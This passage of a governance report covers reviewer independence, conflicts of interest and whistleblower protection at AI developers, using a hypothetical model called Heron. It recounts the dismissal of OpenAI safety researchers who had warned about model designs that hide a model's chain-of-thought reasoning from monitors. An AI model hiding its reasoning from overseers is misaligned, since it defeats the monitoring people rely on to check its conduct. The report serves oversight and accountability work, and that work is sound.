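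A committee whose members always agree may have settled its disagreements before it meets. To check this, Heron's developer could ask each member to submit a short written opinion before talking to the others. Members could still change their minds at the meeting, and the record would show which argument persuaded them. If the written opinions also become identical, an auditor can interview members separately about what worried them and who contacted them before the meeting.

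### Reading the warning signs

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so an investigator should treat it as a reason to look further.

| Warning sign | Innocent explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An approval dated after the launch | The approver agreed in time and signed late | Ask the approver separately what evidence they had, and when |
| A claim that the lawyers or the safety team agreed, with no document | They answered by telephone | Ask them to state in writing what they cleared |
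| Fewer finished tests than planned tests | Some tests had become useless | Ask the testers who dropped each test and why |
| A draft finding that becomes milder without a recorded reason | Someone corrected a mistake | Ask the original author whether the new version is right |
| A new release label after a bad result | The team really did reduce the product's reach | Compare its users, tools and abilities before and after |
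| A relaxed rule while a model is in testing | The old rule was mistaken | Apply both versions of the rule to the model |
| A run of exceptions for one team | The team does more releases or unusual work | Compare its share of exceptions with its share of releases |
| A committee that never disagrees | Engineers fixed the problems before the meeting | Look for earlier objections in drafts and test records |

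Runs of exceptions need care because small numbers can mislead. Suppose four teams each make a quarter of the releases, and the company grants five exceptions in six months. If exceptions fell at random, a particular team would have a 1 in 64 chance of getting at least four. But an auditor who looks at all four teams would have a 1 in 16 chance of finding one with that many. Such a result is unusual enough to justify reading the five files, but far too weak to accuse anybody. It would be stronger evidence if the same manager had granted all five in the week before a launch.

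### What can stay informal

Engineers may object that informal contact gets problems fixed quickly. If a reviewer notices that one of Heron's filters has stopped working, the best response is to walk over to the engineer responsible, who may be able to repair it within hours. If reviewers had to fill in a form before every such conversation, they would have fewer of them, and Heron would be less safe.

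Informal contact also helps expose circumvention. McCauley learned of the India test because an employee mentioned it in passing after a meeting. Sutskever collected about 70 pages of messages as evidence against Altman and sent them to fellow directors in a form that would disappear, because he feared Altman. Recording every conversation at a company would probably discourage warnings like these and push people with something to hide onto their private phones.

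A workable rule is that advice may be informal, but the company must record approvals, exceptions and changes to findings, because these are the points where a conversation changes what the decision-maker relies on. An unrecorded approval does not count, however senior the person who gave it. Each record needs only the decision, the reason, the date and the name of the person who decided, so it should take a minute or two to write.

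Under this rule, the reviewer and the engineer can discuss Heron's broken filter freely. The report should still state that the filter failed and that the engineer repaired it, because the committee needs to know how often Heron's filters break. If the product lead asks the reviewer to hold back a bad result over the weekend, the reviewer would have to record an exception and the reason for it. Few people would want to sign a record that they kept a result from the release committee until after its vote.

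Emergencies sometimes leave no time for written approval. If attackers are exploiting a weakness in Heron, an authorised executive should be able to approve a repair by telephone and enter the approval in the record within 24 hours. The record should show the times of the approval and of the entry, so that auditors can count how often teams use the emergency route and check whether the emergencies were real. A team that uses this route before every launch is probably doing so to avoid the committee.

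Two people can still agree to leave something out of the record, but the rule makes the omission a clear breach, which the reviewer can cite when refusing a friend's request. It also lets auditors compare the record with others that neither person controls. If a reviewer and a product lead agree by phone to delay a result, the log on the computer that ran the test will still show when the test finished.

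## Whether friendships and shared careers bias reviewers

Most bias is probably less deliberate than knowingly holding back a bad result as a favour to a friend. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, argue that most professionals do not notice the pressures that slant their conclusions and sincerely believe their judgement is sound. If so, even an honest reviewer's assurance of being unbiased is weak evidence.

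### How a tie changes a judgement

Moore and colleagues wrote about accountants after the collapse of the energy company Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts. They suggest that auditors give way in small steps, a process they call moral seduction. In the first year, an auditor accepts an accounting practice that the rules barely allow. The next year the client goes slightly beyond the rules, and the auditor says nothing, because objecting would mean explaining last year's silence. In the third year the auditor approves a clear violation and hopes the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth year both are covering up. This sequence is a hypothesis, not an account of what happened at Enron.

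The same could happen with Heron. A reviewer might accept a thin test of the filters because the engineers promise a better one next time. When the next version arrives with the same thin test, rejecting it would mean admitting that the earlier approval was a mistake. By then the reviewer also has lunch with the engineers most days. Moore and colleagues expect the slide to be worst when honesty would disappoint people one works with daily, because the disappointment is certain and immediate, while exposure would come much later, if at all.

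Ties also change how people read evidence. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports experiments in which affiliation with an interested party skewed people's private judgements as well as their public statements, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. The private judgements matched the public statements, so the participants apparently believed their own biased assessments. A tie in an experiment is weak compared with a ten-year friendship, so the result is better evidence that ties can bias judgement than of how strongly they do so in a workplace.

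People are also more cautious about making a biased proposal than about approving someone else's, according to research that Moore and colleagues cite. A reviewer who comments on a developer's draft risk assessment is in the approver's position. Heron's developer could counter this with little effort by asking the reviewer to write down an estimate of the danger before opening the draft.

### Measured effects on boards, accountants and factory auditors

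Most of the measurements come from studies of company directors and accountants, whose careers leave a public record. *It pays to have friends* (Hwang and Kim, 2009) studied the boards of America's 100 largest companies from 1996 to 2005. Under the usual rules, directors are independent if they have no financial or family tie to the chief executive or the company. Hwang and Kim added a social test, which a director failed by having at least two things in common with the chief executive, such as military service, region of birth, academic subject, industry, or a university they had attended at about the same time.

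Under the usual rules, 87 per cent of the boards had an independent majority, but only 62 per cent did when the social test was added. After adjusting for company size and other differences, boards that passed both tests paid the chief executive about $3.3 million a year less, where average pay was $12.8 million. Their decisions on pay and dismissal also followed the company's performance more closely. But the test measures similarity more than friendship. A director from Texas and a chief executive from Georgia who both studied engineering would count as tied even if they first met in the boardroom.

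Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014), in *The audit committee*, studied something closer to friendship itself. They looked at the directors who oversee a company's accounts and its outside auditor, using American companies from 2004 to 2008. When these directors had friendship ties to the chief executive, the company bought fewer audit services and manipulated its reported earnings more. Its auditors were also less likely to warn that it might fail or to report weaknesses in its controls.

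According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014), almost 40 per cent of about 2,000 companies had audit committees with social ties to the chief executive. The friendships in the study came from clubs, charities and leisure groups. Neither a shared employer nor a shared university had a significant effect on its own. Research from China did find harm from university ties, so the study is only partly reassuring for AI, where former colleagues are common.

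In China, the individual accountants sign the audit report, so researchers can check whether they attended the same university as the client's executives. *Do school ties between auditors and client executives influence audit outcomes?* (Guan et al., 2016) found that auditors with this tie earned higher fees, and that their clients more often had to revise their profits downwards later. CUHK Business School's *Guanxi and Auditing*, which summarises this study and a companion to it, adds that connected auditors gave more favourable opinions even to companies in financial distress. The later revisions suggest that the favourable opinions were wrong, rather than that connected auditors had better clients.

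The companion study by He, Pittman and colleagues, *Do social ties between external auditors and audit committee members affect audit quality?*, found that auditors were about 33 per cent less likely to qualify or reject a client's accounts when they had a university tie to its audit committee. If auditors without a tie objected to six sets of accounts in 100, for example, those with one would object to about four. *Do Alumni Relationships between Executive Directors and Auditors Matter*, by Wang, Chen and Zhang, found more earnings manipulation where these alumni ties existed, using Chinese data from 2009 to 2019. These effects may be smaller outside China, which CUHK Business School describes as having weak law enforcement and an economy that runs on personal connections. The school also reports that school ties did less harm at large audit firms and when the auditor was based far from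 the client.

Factory audits offer a cleaner comparison. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries, all conducted by one auditing company between 2004 and 2009. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, or 6.2 instead of the average 6.5. This estimate compares audits of the same factory and allows for the number of earlier visits. The company assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so they could not easily arrange to return to a factory where they had friends.

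Familiarity may explain this, but managers may also have learned what a particular auditor looks for and fixed only that. In either case, a new auditor would find more violations. The effect was half the size of the one associated with having the factory or its agent pay for the audit, and it was small compared with the effect of skill. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine courses recorded about one more violation than a team whose best-trained member had taken two.

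### Why some ties do no harm

Friendly reviewers may also learn more. In 2007, the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira used a mathematical model to make this argument about company boards. A chief executive who tells the directors more gets better advice, but also gives them more grounds to interfere. If the directors are strict, the chief executive may tell them less, so shareholders can sometimes do better with a friendlier board.

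Some evidence is consistent with this. He and colleagues cite Korean research in which social ties between auditors and chief executives were associated with more reliable earnings figures. They also cite work in which companies had fewer control weaknesses if a former partner of an audit firm sat on the audit committee. In American companies, social ties between managers and the audit committee have been associated with fewer corrections to company accounts, while ties to the committee that sets pay have been associated with higher pay.

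Ties may therefore help when the main difficulty is finding out what is going on, and hurt when the reviewer has to refuse a request. A safety review involves both, so at Heron's developer, a former colleague of the engineers could be the best person to find out which logs are incomplete, while a stranger could be the best person to decide whether the gaps should stop the release.

Most of these results, good and bad, are correlations. A company with something to hide may choose friendly overseers on purpose. The friendship would then be a symptom, and replacing the friend would change little if the same manager chose the successor. Graduates of one university may also cluster in a city or industry where company accounts differ for other reasons. A fall in reported weaknesses can mean that controls improved or that the auditor reported less of what was wrong.

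Deaths make a better test, because companies don't choose when they happen. *External Social Networks and Earnings Management*, which covers American listed companies from 2000 to 2017, found that companies manipulated their earnings less after a well-connected executive or director died. However, the connections were to people outside the company, not specifically to its auditors, and a death changes a company in other ways too. Connections from past jobs mattered more than those from education or social life, which is almost the reverse of the pattern on audit committees, so it is too early to say which kind of tie is worst.

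The factory study has the strongest design of the studies of auditors and found one of the smallest effects. A reasonable guess is that familiarity makes the average review slightly too mild, but causes much larger errors in a few cases where a company has picked its friends as reviewers.

### The dispute over AI evaluators

No study has yet measured whether personal ties change what reviewers find at AI developers, although many such ties exist. Critics within AI safety say that outside evaluators call themselves independent while sharing staff, funders and friends with the companies they test. METR's chief executive had worked at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and senior staff at Britain's AI Security Institute had led teams at those companies. Apollo Research received early funding from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had also funded OpenAI. The head of safety at the American government's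 AI safety institute had once shared a house with Anthropic's chief executive.

The critics object to the pattern more than to any one of these people. Evaluators who trained alongside the developers' staff may look for the same problems as those staff do and miss the same ones. They may soften a report to seem reasonable to friends at the company, and a harsh report could keep them from getting their next job. Some of the critics also have an interest in the dispute, because they would rather see the money go to campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

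Others in the field reply that experts are scarce, and that financial regulators hire from banks for the same reason. One pointed out that people can share a house and still disagree in public, and asked for examples of bad decisions instead of lists of acquaintances. Someone answered that a bad decision is easier to hide than a shared home or employer. Another participant thought that having once shared a house was strong evidence that evaluators and developers more broadly belong to one social circle with similar beliefs.

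The request for examples is fair to the individuals, whom nobody should presume guilty, but it would not uncover unconscious bias. American regulators looked for an incriminating memo from an auditor, but Moore and colleagues note that there may be no such memo if nobody intended anything corrupt.

An evaluator could get better evidence by taking its own finished reviews, by people with and without ties, removing the names, and having an untied colleague grade the findings again. Suppose a tied reviewer and this colleague disagree on 20 findings, and the tied reviewer is milder on 15. If each were equally likely to be milder, the chance of the tied reviewer being milder on 15 or more would be about 2 per cent. The colleague's grades could also differ because they know less about the company, so the evaluator would compare these disagreements with those between the colleague and untied reviewers.

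### When reviewers share a blind spot

A shared background can weaken a review even if no reviewer is lenient. Suppose three reviewers examine Heron, and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a certain flaw. If they judge independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7 per cent.

Now suppose that half the time the three reviewers in effect share one judgement, because they learned the same methods from the same people or because two of them defer to the third. The flaw then escapes 30 per cent of the time. The overall chance that it escapes is half of 30 per cent plus half of 2.7 per cent, or about 16 per cent, which is six times as high as when the reviewers always judge independently.

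| How the three reviewers judge | Chance that all three miss the flaw |
|---|---|
| Independently | 2.7% |
| Independently, but each is more lenient and misses 40% | 6.4% |
| With one shared judgement a quarter of the time | 9.5% |
| With one shared judgement half the time | 16% |
| With one shared judgement all the time | 30% |

Two fully independent reviewers would both miss the flaw 9 per cent of the time, which is less often than three reviewers who share one judgement half the time. Adding more people from the same circle barely helps. A hundred such reviewers would still all miss the flaw 15 per cent of the time.

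These numbers are invented, and real reviewers are never fully independent, since some flaws are hard for anyone to see. Still, a developer that can afford a third reviewer should look outside the usual circle, perhaps for someone who has tested safety systems in aviation or banking. That person will miss some flaws that an AI specialist would catch, but will probably catch others that the first two reviewers miss. All three should write down their conclusions before they talk to each other. The developer can also plant a few known flaws and check which ones all three miss.

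Choosing reviewers who differ on paper may not be enough to improve a review. Short and colleagues expected mixed-sex teams to find more violations than single-sex teams. Mixed teams recorded 7 per cent more than all-male teams, but all-female teams recorded almost as many as mixed teams, so mixing the sexes may have added little.

### What each remedy costs

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, since it takes a few minutes and gives up some privacy. After the audit-committee study, Bruynseels urged regulators to consider requiring companies to publish their directors' social ties, because buying the data cost thousands of dollars. CPA Practice Advisor describes an experiment in which 263 private investors preferred companies whose audit committees had no such ties, so investors seem to care about them.

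But disclosure may not make the reviewer less biased. Management And Accounting Web summarises a warning by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore that investors cannot judge how far to discount a conflicted auditor's opinion, and that auditors who disclose a conflict may become more biased. Perhaps these auditors feel that the reader now knows what to expect. Disclosure is therefore more useful when it goes to whoever assigns the reviewers, because that person can pick somebody else. It is better to ask reviewers whom they have lived with, worked under, invested with or gone on holiday with in the past five years than to ask "Are you friends with anyone there?", because people can honestly answer no to that.

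Recusal means that a reviewer with a tie steps aside from the part of the review that the tie affects. This causes few problems if somebody else can take over. But suppose only five outsiders can judge Heron's biology tests, and three of them used to work with the person who wrote the tests. Recusal would leave two, who may both be busy in the week before release.

A ban on owning shares in the developer doesn't affect reviewers who have none, but a former employee whose shares are hard to sell might have to give up more than the reviewing job will ever pay. The ban is at least easy to enforce, because a private company has a record of its shareholders. Friendships are harder to check because nobody keeps a record of them.

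Rotation deals with moral seduction more directly, because a new reviewer has no earlier approvals to defend. Moore and colleagues recommend that companies change audit firms on a fixed schedule. American law requires them to change only the lead partner, every five years. Short and colleagues note that California's greenhouse-gas rules require companies to switch to a different emissions verification firm every six years. Five years would be far too long for a frontier developer, because at one major release every 110 days, a reviewer would see about 16 releases in that time. It makes more sense to rotate reviewers after a set number of reviews.

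Rotating auditors means losing knowledge. Some managers of auditing firms told Short and colleagues that sending the same auditor back made the work faster and cheaper. They also estimated that an auditor's second year at the firm increased the violations recorded by roughly 6 per cent, which was more than a return visit reduced them. Evaluators should therefore move experienced people from one developer to another rather than replace them with beginners. For Heron, the lead reviewer could change every three releases while a colleague who knows the systems stays for one more.

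Cooling-off periods probably have the largest drawbacks of any remedy in such a small field. Making former employees wait a year before reviewing the company excludes the people who know its systems best, and it does not end their friendships. Making reviewers wait a year before taking a job there could put good people off reviewing. The evidence for these bans is also mixed. He et al. cite some studies in which audits got worse when a client's executives had come from the audit firm, and others in which such hiring did no harm or even helped. A narrower version would be for the developer to promise not to hire the lead reviewer for a year. The rest of the team could still take jobs there, and the lead would have less reason to use the review to win one.

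For most reviews, the most worthwhile safeguards are probably to ban everyone involved from holding shares, require them all to make private disclosures, recuse reviewers with close ties, and rotate the lead reviewer. Waiting periods should apply only to the people who sign the conclusions.

### Anthropic's rule on personal ties

Anthropic's safety policy bars any organisation that reviews a Risk Report from having a financial interest in the company. The same ban applies to the people who do the review and to anyone above them in their organisation. These people also may not have a close personal relationship with anyone at Anthropic, which the policy defines as a family or romantic relationship or a shared home. Covering the reviewers' bosses is sensible, because a boss whose partner works at Anthropic could soften a report without writing any of it.

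The rule does not mention friendship, past or future jobs at Anthropic, or shared funders, and it sets no cooling-off period or rotation. A reviewer who left Anthropic last month, sold their shares and is still friends with the head of a safety team would meet its conditions on money and relationships. The policy calls these conditions a minimum, so Anthropic or its Trust, which has to approve the reviewers, could still turn this person down. The rule applies only to formal external reviewers, not to the trusted outsiders who comment on drafts of the report or the staff who challenge it internally.

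Anthropic has good reason to keep its list of banned ties short. People can check who lives with whom, but some would count half the field as friends and others nobody. If Anthropic also excluded friends and former colleagues, it might be left with reviewers who do not understand its models. But nearly all the evidence of bias concerns ties that the list leaves out, such as clubs, universities and repeated visits. Anthropic could keep its current bans and ask reviewers to tell the Trust about a longer list of ties. The trustees could then accept a reviewer with an old friend at the company, as long as the other reviewers did not come from the same circle.

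## Protecting reviewers who disagree or speak to outsiders

Even a reviewer with no friends at the developer may soften a finding for fear of losing their job. Employees may also keep quiet about a failed test or an unrecorded objection if they expect to be punished for mentioning it, and readers of the review will not know that anything is missing.

OpenAI's exit agreements once gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, describes how the agreements permanently barred people from criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance and forecasting, refused in 2024, risking shares that the press valued at $1.7 million to $2 million.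 After Vox reported on the agreements, OpenAI dropped the clauses and said it would not cancel anyone's shares.

### What protection consists of

Suppose a tester discovers that the head of research has cut Heron's worst biology result from the summary for the release committee. The tester needs a way to report this without going through the head of research. Anonymity helps, but if only four people saw the result, the head of research can guess who complained. The investigation needs a deadline before the release, so that its findings can still stop the launch. The board should hear about the report even if the investigators reject it, since otherwise managers alone decide which complaints count. If the company sacks the tester, somebody who does not answer to the head of research must be able to restore the tester's job, pay and access to the test results.

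Using an internal channel is risky. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) cites figures from the SEC, the American financial regulator. In 2021, 75 per cent of successful whistleblowers had reported internally first, compared with 95 per cent of the people in documented retaliation cases. The two groups are not quite comparable, but if they were, people who reported internally first would have been about six times as likely to suffer retaliation. Part of the difference may arise because a company can only punish a reporter it knows about. The National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, advises insiders to generally avoid internal channels, especially those run by company lawyers.

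### The OpenAI dismissals

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal story that the Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Korbak and Balesni led a paper, with Wang as a co-author, on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it answers. These notes later helped OpenAI's researchers investigate the Hugging Face break-in. By summer 2026, people at several AI companies were discussing new model designs that would reason for longer but write less down, and the three raised concerns about this inside OpenAI.

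Balesni and some colleagues drafted a proposal for companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says OpenAI authorised him to speak about it to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, and that he then sent Greenblatt a copy with company secrets removed.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the break-in. METR had hired Greenblatt to help interpret the logs, and Korbak messaged Greenblatt both on OpenAI's internal system and on Signal, an encrypted app. OpenAI staff disagreed about the scope of the inquiry. Mia Glaese, who runs research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders away from OpenAI's intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR would see too little.

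On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a technique that made the model more powerful but left less of its thinking visible. OpenAI started looking for the source, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three researchers to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

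Each describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak says that OpenAI objected to the way Korbak had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote in a post that The Indian Express (2026) reproduced.
- Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies.
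- Wang says the company accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed the inbox for work and had asked nearly a year earlier for the access to end. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. Greenblatt denies being the source of any leak to The Information.

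On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had acted within the working norms of the time and had coordinated their outside contacts with directors and senior executives. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to let its researchers keep talking openly with the rest of the field. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, they also asked for written rules for working with outsiders, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

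OpenAI replied the next day that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It said the dismissals were unrelated to raising safety concerns. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI later told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside group. A spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, and it signed agreements with four outside evaluators in November.

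OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule each of them broke. It is also not publicly known who decided to dismiss them, or whether anyone independent of management reviewed the decision. METR declined to comment on the dismissals. Mowshowitz, who is generally critical of OpenAI, accepts that a company may have good legal and ethical reasons to keep such details private. But those reasons would not explain why the researchers, by their account, received nothing in writing. The use of disappearing messages makes the dispute harder to settle, because the lost messages might have shown whether there was a leak.

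Earlier disputes affect how employees interpret this one, though they are not evidence about what the three researchers in it did. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said the document was a harmless brainstorming note that he had shared with three outside researchers. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

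Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. OpenAI says many of its researchers work productively with outside safety organisations. Nobody has published a survey that could settle this. A chilling effect is plausible even if the dismissals were justified, because employees who do not know what the three did wrong can only be sure of avoiding it by talking less.

### When cooperation and a breach look alike

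OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (OpenAI, 2026), revised in January, defines misconduct to include using unapproved communication channels and disclosing confidential information to third parties without authorisation. The Signal messages may have been a straightforward violation. But Korbak's job included explaining OpenAI's systems to outsiders, and the policy does not specify what an employee with that job may tell them. If an evaluator asks why a model's working notes skip several steps, an honest answer could help explain the logs but also reveal something about the design. A security officer might treat that answer as a leak, even though the evaluator would consider it cooperation.

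Two weeks after the dismissals, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Anthropic said its staff should share information with the team, except in certain categories. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture.

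Anthropic's employees therefore have a much better idea of what they may say. But the three researchers at OpenAI were worried about architecture. If a new design hid a model's reasoning, an employee who followed the rule strictly could not explain to METR how it did so. A better rule would let staff describe the effect of a design, for instance that the model now writes down half as many steps, without describing the design itself.

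### The published policies of Anthropic and OpenAI

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published. As of January 2026, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published one. xAI had told the Future of Life Institute that it had a policy, but had not made it public.

OpenAI handles reports of misconduct differently from safety concerns. For misconduct, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, investigates it and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it.

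There is a case for this distinction, because reasonable people disagree about whether Heron is safe enough, and a compliance officer cannot settle that question the way they would a false expense claim. But a tester who reports that Heron's safeguards are too weak might be told only that the appropriate people have already considered the matter. It would help if a director who took no part in the decision had to read the complaint and reply to it.

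OpenAI also lists Global Security Investigations, the team that questioned the three researchers about the leak, among the teams to which staff can report misconduct. Employees can choose another channel, but some may now hesitate to use any.

Anthropic has published a narrower process for reporting violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Staff may take complaints to the Responsible Scaling Officer or to at least one executive who does not report to that officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. This improves on the arrangement AIWI described in December 2025, when such complaints went to Anthropic's president. But the policy has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves Risk Reports together with the officer.

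| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Possible violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Misconduct and safety concerns |
| Anonymous reports | Yes | Yes; OpenAI says it cannot see identifying metadata |
| Deadline | "Promptly" | Update on misconduct within 30 days; none for safety concerns |
| What the board hears | Quarterly updates on all reports; prompt notice of confirmed violations with a material safety risk | Serious misconduct may go to the audit committee, and safety concerns to the safety committee |
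| Protection afterwards | Promise to protect reporters from retaliation | Ban on retaliation; possible check 30 to 45 days after some cases close |
| Appeal | None in the policy | None in the policy |

The quarterly updates are the strongest part of Anthropic's process, because managers cannot keep a complaint from the board by deciding it has no substance. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people raising safety concerns in public. AIWI welcomed Anthropic's commitment to monitor how well its reporting system works, but noted that the company had not said what it would measure.

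AIWI judged that OpenAI's revision had significantly or partly addressed 8 of its 13 recommendations. But it found no assurance that the compliance team is independent of executives, no way to appeal, and no clear statement that employees could enforce the promises in court. American companies can usually dismiss staff without giving a reason, so a promise not to retaliate may have little legal force unless a statute supports it.

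### What the law protects

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve any. Some laws also exclude people who complain only to their employer. The US Supreme Court has ruled that the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial law, protects whistleblowers from retaliation only if they have reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission.

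California's SB 53 closes part of this gap. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report to the attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. In court, the employee must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons. Shifting the burden of proof to the developer helps employees, who can rarely prove why their employer sacked them.

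Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, tell the person who made the report every month how the investigation is going, and inform officers and directors every quarter. AIWI could not find commitments to these monthly or quarterly updates in OpenAI's policy, though the company may provide them in practice.

The law covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a stolen copy of Heron while doing other work might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. AIWI points out that OpenAI does not restrict who can use its anonymous channel.

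SB 53 does not list METR or other private evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures. A reviewer who tells METR about a danger without authorisation therefore cannot rely on this protection, even if telling the attorney general the same thing would be protected. If the three OpenAI researchers went to court, the Act would probably help them more with the concerns they raised internally than with their messages to Greenblatt.

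Congress has not passed a federal law for AI whistleblowers. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley had tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. According to AIWI, it would let them sue in federal court even if they had signed an arbitration agreement, and recover double back pay and legal fees.

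### Boeing's in-house certification staff

Aviation has more experience with reviewers who work for the company they review. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some Boeing employees certify on its behalf that parts of an aircraft meet safety rules, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers.

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report, published in September 2020, cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of reviewers perceived undue pressure and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey measured perceptions and cannot show that pressure caused the crashes, but it gave Boeing evidence two years before the first crash that many of its reviewers were afraid to report pressure.

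In December 2020 Congress made it illegal for supervisors to interfere with these employees' certification work, with civil penalties for violations. The law also barred manufacturers from preventing these employees from contacting the FAA, and required the agency to approve newly selected staff. An expert panel created by the law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of this work had reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that some remained, particularly in decisions about pay and the order of layoffs.

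The comparison with AI has limits, since an AI developer's safety staff do not act for a regulator, and METR cannot fine anyone. But managers at an AI company could also punish reviewers through pay or bad performance ratings without dismissing them. Heron's developer could ask its board committee to approve pay decisions for senior reviewers, and it could ask its own staff Boeing's two survey questions every year.

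### A written sharing protocol

A developer could give every employee who works with outside evaluators a short document with these rules, here applied to Heron:

1. **People and purpose.** The company names the employees and evaluators who may exchange information, and the subject of the review. Other employees may contact the evaluators about safety and answer their questions on the same terms.
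2. **Default.** Staff may share anything relevant to the review unless it belongs to a closed category.
3. **Closed categories.** The list is short and includes examples, such as customer data and the details of Heron's architecture. Staff may always describe how a secret feature affects safety, and may tell the evaluator that they are withholding something.
4. **Channels.** The company provides an encrypted messaging system that includes the evaluators. Messages remain for two years, and managers cannot read them. Internal audit can open them only with written permission from a named director.
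5. **Private interviews.** Evaluators may speak to staff without a manager present, as METR has proposed to developers. The company does not ask staff what they said.
6. **Doubtful cases.** A named person answers questions about sharing in writing within one working day. If no answer arrives, the employee may tell the evaluator that the question is pending.
7. **Social contact.** Employees may remain friends with evaluators and discuss published research with them on any app. They keep unpublished information about Heron on the approved channel.
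8. **Mistakes.** An employee who sends or opens something by mistake reports it within 24 hours. The company does not punish a first honest mistake.
9. **Suspected breaches.** The employee receives the allegation in writing, including the rule and the date, and has a chance to reply. Investigators search a personal phone only with consent or a court order.
10. **Dismissals.** A board committee must approve the dismissal of anyone who has worked with an evaluator or reported a concern in the past year. The committee sees the full evidence, even if the public never does, and can reinstate the person.
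11. **Replacing a contact.** If the company removes an evaluator's contact, it tells the evaluator the same day and lets the evaluator interview that person.
12. **Legal rights.** None of these rules restricts reports to authorities or any other disclosure that the law protects.

A developer must still be able to dismiss an employee who sells Heron's design to a competitor. The protocol would make such a case easier to prove, because the employee could not claim to have misunderstood the rules. The evaluator would need to accept the closed categories and the messaging system before work starts.

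### Figures for the board

AIWI recommends that companies track how many reports they receive, what share are anonymous, how often the people who make them face retaliation, and how satisfied those people are. The board of Heron's developer could ask for these figures every quarter.

| Figure | Possible problem | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, by department | Heron's testers never report anything | They resolve problems in conversation |
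| Share of anonymous reports | A rise may mean that staff trust managers less | The company has just advertised its hotline |
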